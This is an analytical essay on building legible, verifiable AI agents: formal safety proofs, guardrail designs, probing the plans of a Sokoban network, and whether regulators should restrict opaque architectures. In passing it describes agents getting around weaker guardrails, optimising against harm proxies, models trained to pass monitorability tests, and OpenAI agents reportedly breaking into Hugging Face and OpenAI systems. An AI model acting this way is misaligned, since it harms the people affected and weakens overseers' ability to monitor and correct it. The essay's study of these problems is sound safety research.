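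*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Yann LeCun, 2022) proposes agents that plan by minimising a cost. A learned world model predicts the result of each possible sequence of actions, a cost module scores the results, and the agent carries out the sequence with the lowest score. Engineers write some of the costs, so a safety rule could be a large fixed penalty for coming within a metre of a person.

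Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service would have a bounded task, such as designing a part or testing a design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credits his later Open Agency Model with separating the jobs of specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

The last proposal is to keep language agents reasoning in readable text, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends.

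| Proposal | What is legible, and to whom | What one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | World model and specification, to experts and regulators | Whether the assumptions are acceptable and the certificate is valid |
| Scientist AI | Theories and explanations, to its users | Why it considers a plan dangerous |
| Objective-driven agents | Hand-written costs, to engineers | Which penalties a plan incurs, according to the world model |
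| Bounded services | Tasks, plans and results passed between services, to managers | Whether each service stayed within its task |
| Readable reasoning | Written reasoning, to people and other models | Whether the text shows an intention to misbehave |

### What exists in 2026

Guaranteed Safe AI exists only for narrow tasks. The vancomycin controller has a specification, a model of the body and a machine-checked proof, and the verified harnesses for LLM agents have similar components. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to extend the approach. Delgrange, who also wants verifiable world models, still presented them as a research agenda in 2026 and wrote that the assumptions behind current methods "collapse" in open-ended settings.

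Scientist AI has funding, but the system isn't finished. Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany in September. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had a formal safety case for its guardrail. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. A safety case for a design is useful, but it can't replace tests of the finished system.

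Objective-driven agents have come further. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms used it to pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. Drexler's division of work resembles today's teams of language models, but those teams usually consist of copies of one general-purpose model. The sepsis teams showed that dividing a task can also make it less likely that anyone checks the whole. Readable reasoning is the only one of the five in everyday use, but it has weakened in recent models.

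### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more detailed models and data than anyone can obtain.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies first that a proof can allow for an imperfect model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A rule proved within the model then holds in reality with probability at least

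$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent that takes 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of making no errors if its error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, is one in a million, but only a 37% chance if $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to show that $\varepsilon$ is that small in situations the agent may have helped create.

Its second reply concerns people, the hardest thing to model. The model can list everything they might do rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can require the agent to be safe in every case. Suppose workers may walk in any direction at up to two metres per second. A robot that travels at the same speed and brakes at one metre per second squared needs two seconds and two metres to stop. A worker can cover four metres in that time, so the robot must start braking whenever anyone is within six metres. This works, although in a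 busy warehouse the robot would rarely reach full speed. For an agent that gives advice, the list would include almost anything a person might do with the advice, so hardly any useful advice would be provably safe.

The third and weakest reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. A dangerous AI only needs a model that is accurate about one plan, but a safety proof needs one that is accurate about every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read.

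Delgrange suggests having a language model write the world model as a program, which people could read. A model checker tests the program against the specification, and the language model revises it when the check fails or when the robot finds something unexpected, such as a blocked corridor. The checker can find contradictions in the program, but only experience in the warehouse can show whether the program is accurate.

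Specifications are just as difficult to write for open-ended tasks. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, a developer would need to define harm and model what each user will do next. Banning only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful avoids this, but the developer would then have to read its beliefs. Measurable substitutes for harm tend to fail when an agent optimizes for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the rule measures harm by counting complaints, an agent that plans well may find advice that harms people without making them complain.

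The proposal starts with cases where the rule is simple, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. These would be valuable even if nobody ever specified harm in general, but they restrict the equipment an agent might use rather than the agent's own judgment.

### Would legible agents lose to opaque ones?

Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only inform people would lose to systems that act. Agents respond faster, and they can learn better because they choose their own data and experiments. A company that insisted on a readable world model might be at a similar disadvantage.

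*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds that much of the cost comes only once. A company has to repeat empirical tests for every new system, but once it has a good specification and a scalable verifier, checking the next system should cost much less. This seems right for stable rules, such as payment approvals, but less convincing for a world model that has to be updated as the world changes.

Another reply is that only the guardrail has to be legible, so the agent behind it can be opaque. But according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the agent could get around it. So even if Scientist AI is used only as a guardrail, the question remains whether it can match the capabilities of an opaque agent.

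The paper argues that its design could keep up because the network learns from examples that the world model generates. More computation would then improve the network even without new data, and its estimates would converge to the correct probabilities. With finite computation, though, training can miss a good theory. The paper compares the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Adding all existing scientific theories to the search helps, but not with dangers that no scientist has described.

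The evidence so far is mixed. Waymo's explicit lists of objects show that a competitive product can use legible interfaces, but Waymo supplements the lists with learned vectors.

### Readable plans with unreadable scores

Anyone could read KataGo's planned moves, but it still lost to ring attacks because its neural network misjudged the positions. V-JEPA 2 has a similar weakness. It scores each plan by how close its predicted outcome is to a goal picture, but it compares the two as long lists of unlabeled numbers, so an engineer can see which plan scored best but not why.

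In Guaranteed Safe AI, an opaque score only chooses among plans that the verifier accepts, so a bad score can make the robot slow but not unsafe. This holds as long as the verifier has no learned parts, but it usually needs them for rules about people, because something must decide whether the shape in aisle 7 is a person. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this at level 4 of its scale for specifications, where top-level logic relies on neural networks to connect words to physical states. This moves the unreadable part from the planner into the specification, where a mistake matters more.

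The proposal also argues that a legible world model may be easier to build than a legible policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but no one can write down how to play chess well. In a warehouse, the legible policy can be easier to build. "Stop if anything moves within six metres" is a complete policy for avoiding people, and is far shorter than any model of how people move. The proposal says that which one is easier depends on the domain and has to be learned from experience.

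Long plans are also hard to review. At ten seconds per step, reviewing a plan with 10,000 steps takes about 28 hours, and an attentive reader could still miss a dangerous combination of harmless steps. Drexler proposes approving smaller tasks separately, but this makes such combinations easier to miss. Scientist AI would let the user ask for more detail about any part of an explanation, which helps only if the user knows where to ask. Guaranteed Safe AI has the best answer, because people read the specification and the world model instead of the plan, and a checker that may be only a few hundred lines long verifies the certificate. This works only for properties that someone has managed to specify.

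### Training first and reading the planner afterwards

Developers could also let training produce whatever planner works best and then try to read it. Researchers have had some success doing this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban using only reward, with no built-in world model or search program. It still behaved like a planner and solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

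In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in the network's hidden state. They trained simple probes on that state to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square of the maze, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Together, the predictions mapped the route the agent was about to take.

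An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the information could be a by-product of some other calculation. To test this, the researchers set up mazes with a short and a long route, and changed the agent's hidden state in the direction the probes associated with the long route. The agent then tended to take the long route, which is good evidence that the plan influences its actions. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

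In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also controlled the agent's moves through probes. They found that the agent sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute. A 2025 follow-up traced part of the algorithm. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps so that another route can replace them.

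This account of a learned planner is more detailed than most researchers would have expected, but the conditions were favourable. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, whereas Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The mazes are ten squares by ten, and the hidden state is laid out like the maze, so the researchers knew where to look and what to look for. Nobody has a similar guide to the hidden state of an agent that does tasks on the internet.

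The experiments also show that the plan affects the agent's actions, but they don't rule out other influences. A different learned habit could take over in an unusual position. To prove that it can't, researchers would have to convert the whole network into a program and verify the program. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues automatically converted 32 of 62 small networks, but those networks did simple jobs such as adding binary numbers.

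### What cheap proofs change

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second would take 197 days without a break. The certification didn't require that, because people only had to check the statement and trust the checker. For a complex number $s$, the statement is

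$$\zeta(s)=0\;\wedge\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of every symbol in it long before anyone had a proof.

This greatly weakens the old objection that proofs about software take too much expert labour. A company could prove its harness correct again after every update, and could attempt proofs that would once have taken a team years.

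But the Riemann hypothesis had a perfect specification and, as a statement about numbers, needed no world model. The aisle rule has neither advantage. A better prover would not have corrected the safety filter's assumption about braking on a wet floor. Proofs that are easy to produce can even make a bad specification more dangerous, because a company can collect thousands of certificates without anyone asking whether they restrict the actions that matter. The language model that left a list of tool calls empty produced a valid proof that did not restrict those actions.

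*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI can help with specifications too, by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. The warehouse owner might then have to decide whether a robot already in an aisle may keep moving when a worker walks in. That is much easier than judging whether a formula is right, but the owner still has to make the decision.

As proofs become easier to produce, the case for legible design gets stronger, because a prover needs a precise statement to prove. A typed action or a labelled map gives engineers terms for writing one. With a network that turns pixels into wheel speeds, engineers lack a definition of a person to use in the statement, and a prover can't supply it.

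### Should rules restrict opaque designs?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy it. Some researchers want to go further and ban recurrent architectures outright. When reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra used one, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the reports were true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim.

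There is also a legal argument. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that more capable AI must not come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. They point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into systems at the AI hosting company Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. If nobody can reconstruct what an agent was trying to do, it is hard to establish what went wrong or who should be held responsible.

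If loops make a model better at a given size, a developer who avoids them for safety's sake loses customers to one who doesn't. Unlike a voluntary norm, a binding rule would also remove that disadvantage, and it would be least disruptive before many products depend on the technique.

Architecture is a poor basis for a law. A ban on loops would forbid a model that runs 48 layers four times but allow one with 192 ordinary layers, even though both have the same depth. A limit on depth would treat them alike but ignore differences in training. Wang and colleagues compared a small looped model with ordinary ones and found that it was not systematically harder to monitor. The Sokoban network was also recurrent, and researchers could read its plans even though it produced no text.

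A ban could also rule out better safety techniques, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns is a risk of firm commitments to protect written reasoning in its current form. For example, training that corrects the reasoning itself might improve a model's behaviour considerably while making its text somewhat less informative. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't reliably tell from a model's answers whether it contains loops and would need access to the developer's code.

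Regulators could instead set requirements for monitorability and let developers choose how to meet them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, counting any available evidence, not just written reasoning. Under that definition, a latent-reasoning model with reliable probes could pass, and an ordinary transformer that writes misleading text could fail. The risk is that developers would train their models to do well on the test. AISI also says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so any numerical threshold set now would be partly arbitrary.

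Requiring developers to test and disclose is easier to justify at this stage than a ban. The rule could make them give outside evaluators access to the model's reasoning and internals, and report how monitorability changed with each major change in architecture. Developers often train small versions of a new design alongside the old one on the same data. Publishing monitorability results for those pairs would provide the controlled comparison still missing from the debate about loops.
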